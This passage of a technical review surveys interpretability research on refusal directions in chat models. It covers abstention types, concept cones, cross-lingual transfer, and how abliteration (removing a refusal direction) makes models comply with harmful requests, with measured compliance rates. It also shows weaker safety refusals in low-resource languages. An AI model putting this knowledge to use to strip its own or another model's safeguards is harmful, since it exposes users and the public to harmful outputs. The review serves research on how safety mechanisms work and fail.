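| Professional advice | 0.51 | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| No determinate answer | 0.31 | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Missing ability | 0.30 | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Model treated as a person | 0.23 | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Missing information | 0.13 | 34% | 11% | 15% |

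With the safety direction removed, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in most of the non-safety groups. Joad and colleagues conclude that these abstentions involve components that the safety direction does not capture. The results for Gemma are the easiest to interpret, because the researchers chose 47 prompts per group that Gemma had declined before the intervention. Removing the direction ended more than half of Gemma's abstentions even in the non-safety groups, so the direction contributes to those too. Llama and Qwen received the same prompts but may not have declined all of them to begin with, so their low rates for missing information are hard to interpret.

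Steering gave more uniform results. The test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and the unsteered model had refused exactly half of each. In Gemma, every direction could raise refusals to at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones, but directions will look alike whenever the model refuses nearly everything.

With a weaker push, the four non-safety directions made Gemma refuse 38% to 40% of harmless prompts, compared with 56% to 82% for the others. Every direction made it refuse at least 91% of harmful prompts. The non-safety directions mainly needed a stronger push to have a similar effect. With a stronger push, the direction for treating the model as a person made Gemma refuse 100% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones, close to the 98% and 65% for the hate-speech direction with the weaker push. This supports the claim that the directions offer nearly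 the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, at least in Gemma.

Two results are reasons for caution. In Qwen, the direction for missing information barely changed the refusal rate. In Gemma, the weakest push reported lowered refusals of harmless prompts from 50% to between 20% and 29%, although a push towards refusal should raise them. Joad and colleagues do not explain this drop, so comparisons between directions are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

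The directions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. When Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady, the direction for missing information made it say that it did not understand. The direction for treating it as a person made it say that it was an AI and could not steal. The researchers sorted 25 steered replies per direction by the reason given. In Gemma, all refusals produced by the missing-ability direction cited a lack of ability, and 76% of those produced by the missing-information direction treated the request as unclear. The match was weaker in Llama, where replies under the missing-ability direction most often treated the request as unclear (40%).

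Joad and colleagues attribute these results to a core of features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a style or subject. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Steering with a group's ten highest-ranked features usually raised refusals, while random features had much weaker effects. Combining a group's top features also gave a vector close to its original direction, with average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97. But some resemblance is expected, because they chose features that separate the same kinds of prompt as the direction does.

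The size of the core is uncertain because the reported counts conflict. For each group, the researchers listed the 1,000 highest-ranked of 16,384 features. They reported that 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists, but also that some pairs of lists shared only 731 to 787. The number common to all 11 lists cannot exceed the number common to any two. Pairs that shared more features also did not always have a higher cosine. Hate speech and treating the model as a person shared 936 features and had a cosine of 0.42, while hate speech and the second set of safety concerns shared 771 and had a cosine of 0.88.

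Removing directions gives mixed evidence for a shared core. On a test set that combined all the groups, removing a direction from any single group stopped at most about 14% of Gemma's refusals. The main results give much higher figures, 70% to 87% across the three models, for directions from prompts drawn in turn from every group. But the appendix lists the same figures under other ways of choosing prompts, including one for Qwen that used a single dataset. Directions from prompts drawn in turn stopped only 35% to 46% of refusals on average. A shared core might still exist, but these results also show that a direction's effect depends strongly on the choice of prompts.

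Some features seem to serve more than one kind of refusal. A language model labelled one feature as relating to harmful public messages when given examples from all the groups, but as relating to requests for unsupported media when given only prompts about ability. The feature may respond to something common to both, or the labels may be unreliable.

### Lack of knowledge

None of these groups isolates cases where the model simply lacks a fact, such as who won an award. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* examines this case with 784 factual questions. Qwen3 1.7B answered 30% of them correctly, abstained on 19% and confabulated, or confidently gave a wrong answer, on 51%. All 147 abstentions concerned events that the study classed as later than the model's training data. The model never abstained on the 153 obscure questions about earlier facts, although it got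 two-thirds of them wrong. Its abstentions therefore seem to depend more on signs that a question is about a recent event than on whether it can answer correctly.

The study also compared two ways of deriving a direction from the same activations, a difference in means and the weights of a linear probe trained to separate abstentions from confabulations. The two directions were 63 degrees apart, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.45. They differ because a difference in means ignores how much the prompts vary around each mean, whereas a probe gives less weight to directions with a lot of variation. If both groups have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier has the direction

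$$w = \Sigma^{-1} r.$$

Suppose the difference in means is $r = (3, 1)$, and the activations have a variance of 9 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, with no correlation. Then $w = (1/3, 1)$. The angle between $r$ and $w$ is 53 degrees (a cosine of 0.6), although both come from the same data. The study trained its probe by a different method, but variation in the activations affects it in a similar way. The study's difference in means reflected the topic and recency of the questions, while its probe direction mostly reflected how an abstention starts. The ten tokens ranked highest for the probe direction were all forms of "as", the usual opening of replies that mention a knowledge cutoff.

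Adding the probe direction at the last prompt token made nearly all of 30 previously confabulated replies open like an abstention, but only 30% ended as one, and the others went on to give an answer. Supplying the opening words without changing the activations had about the same effect. A strong push the opposite way turned 77% of 30 abstentions into wrong answers but left 93% of 30 correct answers correct. The direction therefore controls how the reply opens and has little effect on the facts available to the model. Two other directions, found by different methods, had similar effects, although the three were 50 to 81 degrees apart.

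The results were less clear in the other two models. In Gemma 2 2B, moderate pushes turned 30% to 40% of confabulations into abstentions, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. Llama 3.2 3B confabulated on too few test questions for a reliable result. The study did not compare its direction with one for refusing harmful requests, so we do not know whether the two coincide. The low cosines between safety and non-safety groups in the larger Gemma 2 model suggest they would differ, but those groups do not test factual ignorance directly.

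A model can also be less likely to abstain when a question is about a known person or thing. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* cites *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), who found features in Gemma 2 that activate for known entities and suppress abstention. On this account, the model abstains by default, and a known name overrides that default. The model can then confabulate if this control fails. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

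Qwen3 1.7B appears to do the opposite, answering by default and abstaining only when something in the question prompts it to. A search of 32,768 features found several associated with abstention but none that marked confabulation in general. Llama 3.2 3B abstained on 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly, which fits the pattern in Gemma 2 and Claude. Post-training may explain the difference. Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently but wrongly, while the technical reports for Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage.

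### Refusals of harmless requests

Models that refuse harmless requests often seem to have recognised them as harmless, rather than mistaken them for harmful ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a classifier based on end-of-message scores labelled 100% of Llama 2's refused harmless prompts as harmless, along with 79% of Llama 3's and 92% of Qwen2's. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content, was right for 84%, 50% and 50% of the same prompts. An edit might therefore reduce these refusals without affecting how the model recognises harm.

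*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* attempts this by taking a direction for false refusals, subtracting some or all of what it shares with the direction for true refusals, and editing the weights with the result. If the cosine between the two directions is $c$, removing the whole shared part leaves a vector with $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the original length, which is 99% for a cosine of 0.12 but 78% for 0.63. The amount removed determined whether Llama 2 7B would answer the question about fish heads. This suggests that the two directions overlap considerably in that model, because the amount should make little difference when they are almost at right angles.

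Joad and colleagues found a cosine of 0.12 between the two directions in Gemma, which implies much less overlap. The false-refusal direction was less stable, with an average cosine of 0.77 between separate estimates, compared with 0.92 for the other direction, but this much noise explains little of the gap. However, the cosine was 0.39 when the researchers took the direction for harmful prompts from XSTest, so the overlap depends on the prompts.

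A cosine as low as 0.12 is hard to reconcile with the finding that, at the last template token, refused harmless prompts resemble refused harmful ones more than answered harmless ones. With that cosine, only 12% of the length of the shift from the answered harmless mean to the refused harmless mean lies in the direction of the refused harmful mean. For the shift to end closer to the refused harmful mean than to where it started, it would have to be over four times as long as the distance between the answered harmless and refused harmful means, compared with about 1.3 times for a cosine of 0.39. The two studies used different models and prompts, so both results may be correct.

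Two other results from Joad and colleagues are weak evidence about over-refusal. They label their XSTest group as over-refusal, but its direction comes from the unsafe prompts in that dataset, which explains why it resembles the safety directions. They also report that removing the safety direction lowers over-refusal to nearly zero. Gemma had answered the harmless prompts in that test before the intervention, so we would expect a rate near zero even without any improvement.

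Changes to training may also reduce false refusals. Joad and colleagues cite *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), which found that models trained on reasons for refusing instead of stock refusal phrases rejected fewer harmless requests and remained safe.

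## Whether refusal takes one direction or several

Arditi and colleagues claimed that a single direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Several later papers found more than one direction, and a paper from October 2026 again found that one is enough. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers may be counting different things: the directions that pass the removal and addition tests, those that do not affect each other when removed, or those needed to control refusals. For the same network, these counts could be infinite, a handful and one, respectively.

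### Why the counts can differ

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the later layers produce a refusal whenever the two numbers sum to more than 4. Harmful prompts have the activation $(3, 3)$, which sums to 6, and harmless prompts have $(1, 1)$, which sums to 2. Removing the direction $(1, 0)$ from the harmful activation leaves $(0, 3)$, which sums to 3, so the model answers. Removing $(0, 1)$ instead leaves $(3, 0)$, and the model also answers. Adding a vector of length 3 along either direction to the harmless activation raises its sum to 5, so the model refuses.

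Every direction between these two also passes both tests. If $\hat r = (a, b)$ has length 1 and neither number is negative, removing it from $(3, 3)$ leaves a sum of

$$6 - 3(a+b)^2 = 3 - 6ab,$$

which is never more than 3. Infinitely many directions therefore control refusal, and two of them are at right angles, although refusal depends on a single quantity. Each direction is also necessary in the sense of the ablation test, because the model stops refusing without it.

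Directions at right angles can also affect each other. At any one point in the network, removing a unit vector $\hat v$ leaves the component along an orthogonal vector $\hat r$ unchanged:

$$\hat r^{\mathsf T}\big(x - \hat v\hat v^{\mathsf T}x\big) = \hat r^{\mathsf T}x \qquad \text{if } \hat r^{\mathsf T}\hat v = 0.$$

But later blocks take the edited activation as input. Suppose the next block adds half of the first number to the second, which turns $(4, 1)$ into $(4, 3)$. If we remove the direction $(1, 0)$ before that block, the activation becomes $(0, 1)$, and the block leaves it unchanged. The component along $(0, 1)$ is then 1 instead of 3, even though we removed only a direction orthogonal to it.

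### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They started from random vectors and adjusted them in many small steps, each lowering a loss. The loss is low when adding more of the direction makes refusal steadily more likely, and removing it makes the model answer harmful prompts that it used to refuse, without changing its replies to harmless ones.

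They then searched for whole regions in which every direction meets these requirements. Such a region is a concept cone. Given $N$ vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length 1 and at right angles to each other, the cone is

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}.$$

In the toy network, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ define a two-dimensional cone that contains every direction between them. The coefficients $\lambda_i$ cannot be negative, because the effects of the two vectors could then cancel. For instance, adding $(1, -1)$ leaves the sum unchanged and so has no effect on refusal.

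Wollschläger and colleagues tested seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured how often removing each direction led to a harmful reply. All the models had cones of up to five dimensions, but the more dimensions a cone had, the less effective its weakest directions were at producing harmful replies when removed. This decline was faster in the smaller Qwen models. They suggest this is likely because a wider residual stream has room for more directions. The stream holds 5,120 numbers in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model. The number of dimensions we attribute to a model's cone therefore depends on how weak an effect we accept from its worst directions.

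The toy network shows that a cone does not require several mechanisms, but Wollschläger and colleagues argue that different directions capture different aspects of refusal. For each harmful prompt, they tried several directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept the most effective one. This succeeded more often than sampling the same number of replies with one direction removed, although the advantage disappeared as the number of samples grew.

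A single underlying quantity can also produce this result. In the toy network, a harmful prompt at $(5, 1)$ has a sum of 6. Removing $(0, 1)$ leaves a sum of 5, so the model still refuses, but removing $(1, 0)$ leaves a sum of 1, so it no longer does. The reverse is true for a prompt at $(1, 5)$. The two directions complement each other because some prompts reach the threshold mainly through one direction and some mainly through the other, even though the later layers compute only one sum.

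### Representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether orthogonal directions are independent in real models. They found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means, then removed one of the two and measured the cosine between the other and the activations across layers on 128 harmful instructions. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers. Real networks therefore behave like the toy block that copies part of one number into another, except that here the influence ran both ways.

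They propose a stricter condition. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if removing one never changes how strongly the activations express the other:

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu}, \lambda\big), \qquad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\lambda}, \mu\big) \qquad \text{for every layer } l.$$

Here $x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu}$ is the activation at layer $l$ when $\mu$ has been absent from all earlier layers too, so the condition covers indirect effects. In practice, the search only penalised departures from equality and left out the last layers, where the condition would have restricted the model's output too much.

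The search found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of each other. Each had a clearly larger effect than a random direction, but each was weaker than the one before. Removing the first led to harmful replies about 36% of the time, whereas removing the difference-in-means direction did so 53% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. The later directions may be weaker because the search had to satisfy more conditions, or because the model has few independent refusal directions.

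In Gemma 2 2B, removing several independent directions at once worked better than removing fewer, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference in means. Removing several differences in means from different layers brought no such gain. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

That conclusion goes further than the condition they tested. We can give the toy activations a large third number that has nothing to do with refusal, so that harmful prompts lie at $(3, 3, 40)$. Removing $(1, 0, 0)$ then changes the cosine with $(0, 1, 0)$ only from 0.0746 to 0.0748, so the two directions are almost representationally independent. Removing both also lowers the sum further than removing one, yet both affect refusal through that same sum. Representational independence means that the network does not compute one component from the other.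 It does not settle whether later layers combine the two into a single decision, or whether we should then call them two mechanisms or one mechanism with two inputs.

Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions towards the same target replies, which they had produced by removing or adding the difference in means. They note that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and that refusal may also depend on regions they did not find.

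### Curved regions and modulating directions

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, think that refusal occupies a low-dimensional manifold, a region that may curve through the activation space, and that many closely related directions describe different parts of it. They therefore think that orthogonal directions may be the wrong ones to look for. A difference in means replaces the harmful prompts with their average, so it misses how they vary.

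For example, let harmless prompts lie at $(0, 0)$ and two groups of harmful prompts at $(4, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$. The directions from the harmless prompts to the two groups have a cosine of 0.8, so they are similar but not the same. The difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts is $(3, 3)$. Removing its direction moves the groups to $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, so each group still differs from the harmless prompts. Removing both original directions moves both groups to $(0, 0)$, where the harmless prompts lie.

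The main result, that removing several related directions together suppressed refusals more than removing a single one, fits this view. But it does not show that the region is curved, because two flat clusters would give the same result, as in the example. Removing several directions also allows more combinations to choose from, which could explain some of the advantage. The advantage may not be general either, since *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* found that a second direction made little difference in one large model.

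Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, fine-tuned the chat model Llama 3.1 8B to refuse disguised harmful requests, such as those framed as fiction. They then fitted a matrix $W$ and vector $b$ so that $Wx + b$ best predicts the activation after training from the activation $x$ before it. If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$, so $W - I$ describes the change. A singular value decomposition splits $W - I$ into orthogonal directions, ordered by the size $\sigma_i$ of the change along each. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions whose squared values of $\sigma_i$ together reach a chosen share of the total, called the threshold.

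If the sizes are 3, 1 and 1, the squares are 9, 1 and 1, and the largest direction accounts for 82% of the total. The effective rank is 1 for a threshold of 80% and 2 for a threshold of 90%.

With supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers regardless of the threshold, rose to a peak around layer 20 of 32, and fell back to 1 at the end. With preference training, it kept rising until the last layer. In later layers, the largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse about as well as a conventional refusal direction.

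Smaller directions seemed to correspond to features of the disguise. Pan and colleagues traced each one back to the words that contributed most to it. For one prompt they wrote themselves, a direction in a middle layer responded to words such as "Imagine" and "fictional", and another responded to the name "ChatGPT", which the prompt used to set up a role. They also estimated how much each contributed to the dominant direction in a later layer. The fictional-framing direction weakened it (−0.108) and the role-name direction strengthened it (0.094), but both had much less effect than the middle layer's dominant direction (0.517).

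The contributions come from a single prompt, and the method only detects what changed in this extra round of training, so it would miss a feature the model already had, such as recognising toxic content. Still, the findings suggest how one direction and many can coexist. If many features feed into one dominant direction, a researcher could change refusals by acting on any of the features or on the direction itself.

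### How many directions control needs

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, make the case for a single direction. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions that can reliably control it. Let $S(k)$ be the share of replies that show the intended change and are still coherent when researchers add or remove $k$ directions. A behaviour has steering dimensionality $t$ if

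$$S(k+1) \ge S(k) \;\text{ for } k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t) \;\text{ for } k \ge t,$$

for both addition and removal. More directions should therefore help up to $t$ and make little difference beyond it.

They tested removing one, two, three and five directions in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing one was enough to stop refusals of harmful requests in both models, and removing more brought little or no improvement. Removing one also worked when the prompt told the model to decline harmful requests. In the older Llama 2 models that Arditi and colleagues edited, safety instructions in the system prompt had restored many refusals, so the effect of such instructions seems to vary by model.

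Different directions can each be enough to control refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues derived directions from the same prompts by three statistical methods. The leading direction from each method could control refusals in Qwen, and two of the three worked in Llama. They say this agrees with the multiple directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues.

The result was very different when the model refused only because its instructions told it to refuse everything, even a question about nuclear fission and fusion. The researchers looked for directions for this kind of refusal by comparing refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless questions, but even five directions did not give reliable control. Removing them had little effect in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. Removing the directions for refusals of harmful requests did not stop these instructed refusals either. Joad and colleagues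 likewise found that many abstentions unrelated to safety remain after a safety direction is removed.

The study's success with one direction is stronger evidence than its failure with five. The success shows that one direction is enough for the tested prompts, and no behaviour can need fewer. But a better choice of five directions might have worked where these failed. The researchers computed the five from activations at the end of a finished reply, which may reflect a refusal the model has already written rather than its decision to write one. They also removed the directions only in the middle layers, so later layers could have added them back. We therefore can't conclude that instructed refusals need more than five dimensions.

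The findings on refusals of harmful requests are mostly compatible once we distinguish how many directions can control refusal from how many are needed. In Qwen 2.5 3B, Wollschläger and colleagues found a cone of directions, each of which can control refusal, and Wang, Miehling and colleagues found that one direction is enough. The toy network has both properties. The evidence contradicts the idea that a model has only one refusal direction, but it is consistent with one direction controlling most safety refusals.

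Studies disagree on whether removing more directions helps. Wollschläger and colleagues and Piras and colleagues found that it does, whereas Wang, Miehling and colleagues saw little gain. The results probably differ partly because the studies measured success differently. Wang, Miehling and colleagues counted any coherent reply that was not a refusal. The others counted only harmful replies that did what the user asked. On that measure, removing the difference in means from Qwen 2.5 3B succeeded only about 69% of the time, which left more room for improvement. Wang, Miehling and colleagues also used just 50 prompts per condition, too few to detect a gain of a few percentage points. Once most refusals are gone, removing more directions may still make the replies more compliant.

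### Transfer between languages

If a refusal direction represents refusal rather than a way of phrasing it, a direction computed from English prompts should also work in other languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* by translating harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages. They call a language "safety-aligned" if a model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Yoruba did not meet this standard, since Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 1.9% in English, while Gemma 2 9B complied with 56.6% in Yoruba and 0.4% in English.

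Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance in every safety-aligned language and every model tested. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about equally well, with compliance close to or above 90% in the other safety-aligned languages. In Yoruba, removing the English direction from Gemma raised compliance from 57% to 87%, so refusals in Yoruba also depended on this direction. Adding the English direction lowered compliance to 0% in most other languages but only to 28% in Yoruba.

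The researchers attribute this transfer to geometry, because the differences in means for different languages were nearly parallel. A shared direction does not guarantee equally reliable refusals, however. To measure how well harmful and harmless prompts separate, they used the silhouette score. If $a$ is a prompt's average distance to others of its own kind and $b$ its average distance to prompts of the other kind, its score is

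$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

A score near 1 means the groups are clearly separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. In Llama 3.1, the average was 0.50 for English but 0.22 for German and 0.23 for Chinese. A harmful prompt in German or Chinese moves the activation in the same direction as in English, but the shift may not be far enough to cause a refusal.

Their data say little about languages with few digital resources, because Yoruba was the only clear example. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment in Qwen 2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik. At the layer and token position used for English, only the Belarusian direction was close to the English one. The directions for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba diverged from it, and the cosine for Bashkir was about −0.01. The table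 shows how often the model complied with harmful requests in each language:

| Source of the removed direction | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

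High compliance in the last two columns means little by itself, because the model already answered most harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova therefore calculates how much of the possible increase each direction achieved:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}},$$

where $c$ is the compliance rate. The English direction achieved 81% of the possible increase in Bashkir and 89% in Tajik. The Bashkir direction did not work even in Bashkir, where removing it made the model refuse more often.

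Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail to control refusal reliably in any language. That conclusion is a little too strong for Tajik. By the same formula, the Tajik direction produced 63% of the possible increase in Belarusian and 30% in English, far more than chance would explain. It seems to be a poor estimate of something that also affects refusal in other languages.

A shared refusal direction that harmful prompts in Bashkir and Tajik rarely activate explains these failures more simply than a separate direction for each language, since the English direction stopped most of the remaining refusals. A difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts captures refusal only if the model refuses the harmful ones. This model answered about nine in ten of them in both languages, so the resulting vectors may mostly reflect other differences between the prompts. Ivanova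 also found that the Bashkir and Tajik directions came closer to the English one at other layers. The study covers one model and relies on machine translations. Ivanova is not a native speaker of the three languages tested and checked the translations through Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

If languages share the refusal direction, something else must cause the missing refusals. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) examines whether the cause is how models represent harm, comparing 18 languages in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. Probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts well in all but the languages with the fewest resources. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes did little better than chance in late layers, so the models seem to lose the distinction before it can affect refusal. In languages with somewhat more resources, such as Hindi and Turkish, the distinction was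 still present, but it often produced too small a component along the refusal direction to trigger refusal.

Ifebi and colleagues also fitted a five-dimensional refusal cone to English prompts and measured the separation between harmful and harmless prompts along each of its directions. In Qwen, the separation along the main direction was 9.7 for English and averaged 5.3 for the other languages. The separation along the remaining directions was close to zero or negative outside English. They conclude that refusal is effectively one-dimensional across languages, but they did not add or remove any of the directions, and separation is a poor guide to a direction's effect on replies.

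In their comparison of harm representations, the main directions that separated harmful from harmless prompts were 40 to 65 degrees from the English ones in high-resource languages and 85 to 90 degrees in the languages with the fewest resources. The largest angles may mean that the models barely represent harm in those languages, rather than that they represent it along a different direction. If a probe does little better than guessing, its direction is mostly noise, and two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

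On this account, refusals should return if a researcher adds the missing component. Ivanova's results partly support this. Adding the English direction raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen refused from 12% to 59% in Bashkir and from 8% to 57% in Tajik. Adding it in Belarusian brought refusals to 99%, so the later layers also seem to respond less to the direction in Bashkir and Tajik.

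## What else changes when the direction is removed

If the edit affected only refusals, an edited model would answer the harmful requests it used to refuse and respond to everything else as before. Testing this requires measuring how often the model still refuses and how much its other replies have changed. Both measurements have known errors, which explain some of the disagreement about side effects.

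### Refusing, complying and answering well

A model that doesn't refuse a request may still not do what the user asked. For example, a model told to prove that the Earth is flat may explain that it is round. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young collected 32 edited models' replies to harmful prompts and excluded the replies that one classifier labelled as refusals. A second classifier judged only 75.1% of the remaining replies to be harmful.

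*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of models that accept images, lists types of reply that the labels "refused" and "complied" leave out, including soft refusals, refusals that help anyway, and answers that reframe the question.

A model can try to do what it was asked and still get it wrong. Setting aside replies that refuse but still help, the share of replies that comply can't be larger than the share that aren't refusals, and the share that comply competently may be much smaller.

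### Phrase matching and classifier judges

Phrase matching, which Arditi and colleagues used for their refusal score, takes almost no compute, but it misses refusals in unusual wording and counts some answers that come with a warning as refusals. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared it with a trained classifier on 900 replies. Phrase matching labeled 72.2% of the replies as non-refusals, compared with 95.7% for the classifier. Most of the disagreement came from replies that gave a disclaimer and then answered.

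A judge is a model that reads the reply and classifies it. To compare judges with human raters, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Young's 2026 paper cites a comparison with human labels in which phrase matching reached a kappa of 0.37, the open classifier WildGuard 0.61, and language models fine-tuned as judges about 0.81.

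Young then applied phrase matching and WildGuard to the same replies from 42 edited models, each tested on 972 harmful prompts. He had predicted that phrase matching would count fewer refusals than WildGuard. When applied to only the first 100 tokens of each reply, phrase matching gave a refusal rate that was on average 0.5 percentage points higher than WildGuard's. The two rates differed by an average of 7.0 points for individual models, but in both directions, so the differences largely cancelled out. When applied to the full replies, phrase matching gave a rate 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's, mainly because it counted warnings later in long answers as refusals.

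The counts for full replies show how much an average can hide. The two methods disagreed on about 8% of replies from the unedited models and 28% of replies from the edited ones. For the edited models, they agreed on 72% of replies, and chance alone would give 54%, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.39.$$

Kappa was 0.73 for the unedited models, so phrase matching agreed least with the judge on edited models, the ones it is most often used to assess. No human labelled these replies, so we can't tell how often each method was wrong. Two language-model judges agreed with each other much better, at 0.82, but they may share the same errors. If two edited models differ by a few points under phrase matching, the difference may come entirely from the measurement method.

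### How far an edited model departs from the original

To measure changes in other replies, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities $P$ and the edited model's probabilities $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

Suppose the original model opens its reply with "Sure" 80% of the time and "The" 20% of the time, and the edit changes these probabilities to 60% and 40%. The divergence is $0.8\log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2\log(0.2/0.4) \approx 0.09$. It would be 0 if the probabilities hadn't changed. Young (2025) averages the divergence over 100 harmless prompts and treats values below 0.1 as excellent preservation and values above 1 as a substantial shift.

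That measure looks only at the first token of the reply. An edited model could open its answer to an arithmetic problem exactly as the original does and go wrong three steps later. A more thorough measure takes the original model's whole reply $y$, with $T$ tokens, and averages how much less likely each token has become:

$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{edited}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

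Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before token $t$.

In 2026, Young compared both measures for 56 edited models with the change in each model's average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming. First-token divergence had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the change in score, so it did not help identify which models had lost ability. The whole-reply measure had a correlation of −0.48, meaning that models further from the original tended to lose more ability. Young had chosen only models with a first-token divergence of at most 0.1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation harder to detect.

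Still, staying under the limit did not prevent damage. The two models with the largest average losses, Gemma 4 and OLMo 2 after the edit that accounts for output normalisation, both stayed under it. Gemma 4 lost 53.0 points on one programming test and 33.6 on another, while its mathematics score barely changed.

### How multiple choice hides refusals

Many knowledge tests use multiple-choice questions. Epifantsev and colleagues tested two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which almost never refused hazardous questions in this format. The models were about as accurate on questions they had refused in open-ended form as on questions they never refused.

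The instruction to reply with a single letter seems to be the cause, rather than the list of options. For questions that Llama usually refused in open form, listing the options without this instruction gave a probability of about 0.5 that its reply would start like a refusal. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05. Qwen3 showed the same pattern.

Epifantsev and colleagues also estimated what each layer would predict as the next token. In the multiple-choice format, Llama's probability for the correct letter rose sharply over a few middle layers. In the open format, its probability of starting a refusal rose more gradually. They then disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of starting a refusal rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the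 same layers changed little. Choosing a letter seems to compete with refusing in Llama, but the effect is small, and refusals did not return in Qwen3.

Removing the refusal direction from Llama left its multiple-choice answers almost unchanged but made refusals less likely in the open format. A multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge could therefore give the same score to a model that refuses such questions and an edited version that answers them. A stable score suggests that the edit preserved the model's knowledge, but it is very weak evidence about refusals or about errors that appear only in longer answers.

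### Knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness

Arditi and colleagues gave each original model and its edited version four standard tests. MMLU covers academic subjects, ARC covers school science, GSM8K consists of mathematical word problems, and TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common false beliefs. The results for two of the models were:

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
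| Llama 3 70B, original | 79.9 | 71.8 | 91.2 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, edited | 79.8 | 71.5 | 90.8 | 59.5 |
| Yi 34B, original | 74.9 | 64.9 | 65.0 | 55.4 |
| Yi 34B, edited | 73.5 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 51.9 |

On the first three tests, the changes were small, with some scores rising and others falling. TruthfulQA scores fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Apart from Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, every edited model scored within the 99% confidence interval of the original on every test. Most of the individual TruthfulQA drops could therefore be chance, but their consistency makes a real effect likely.

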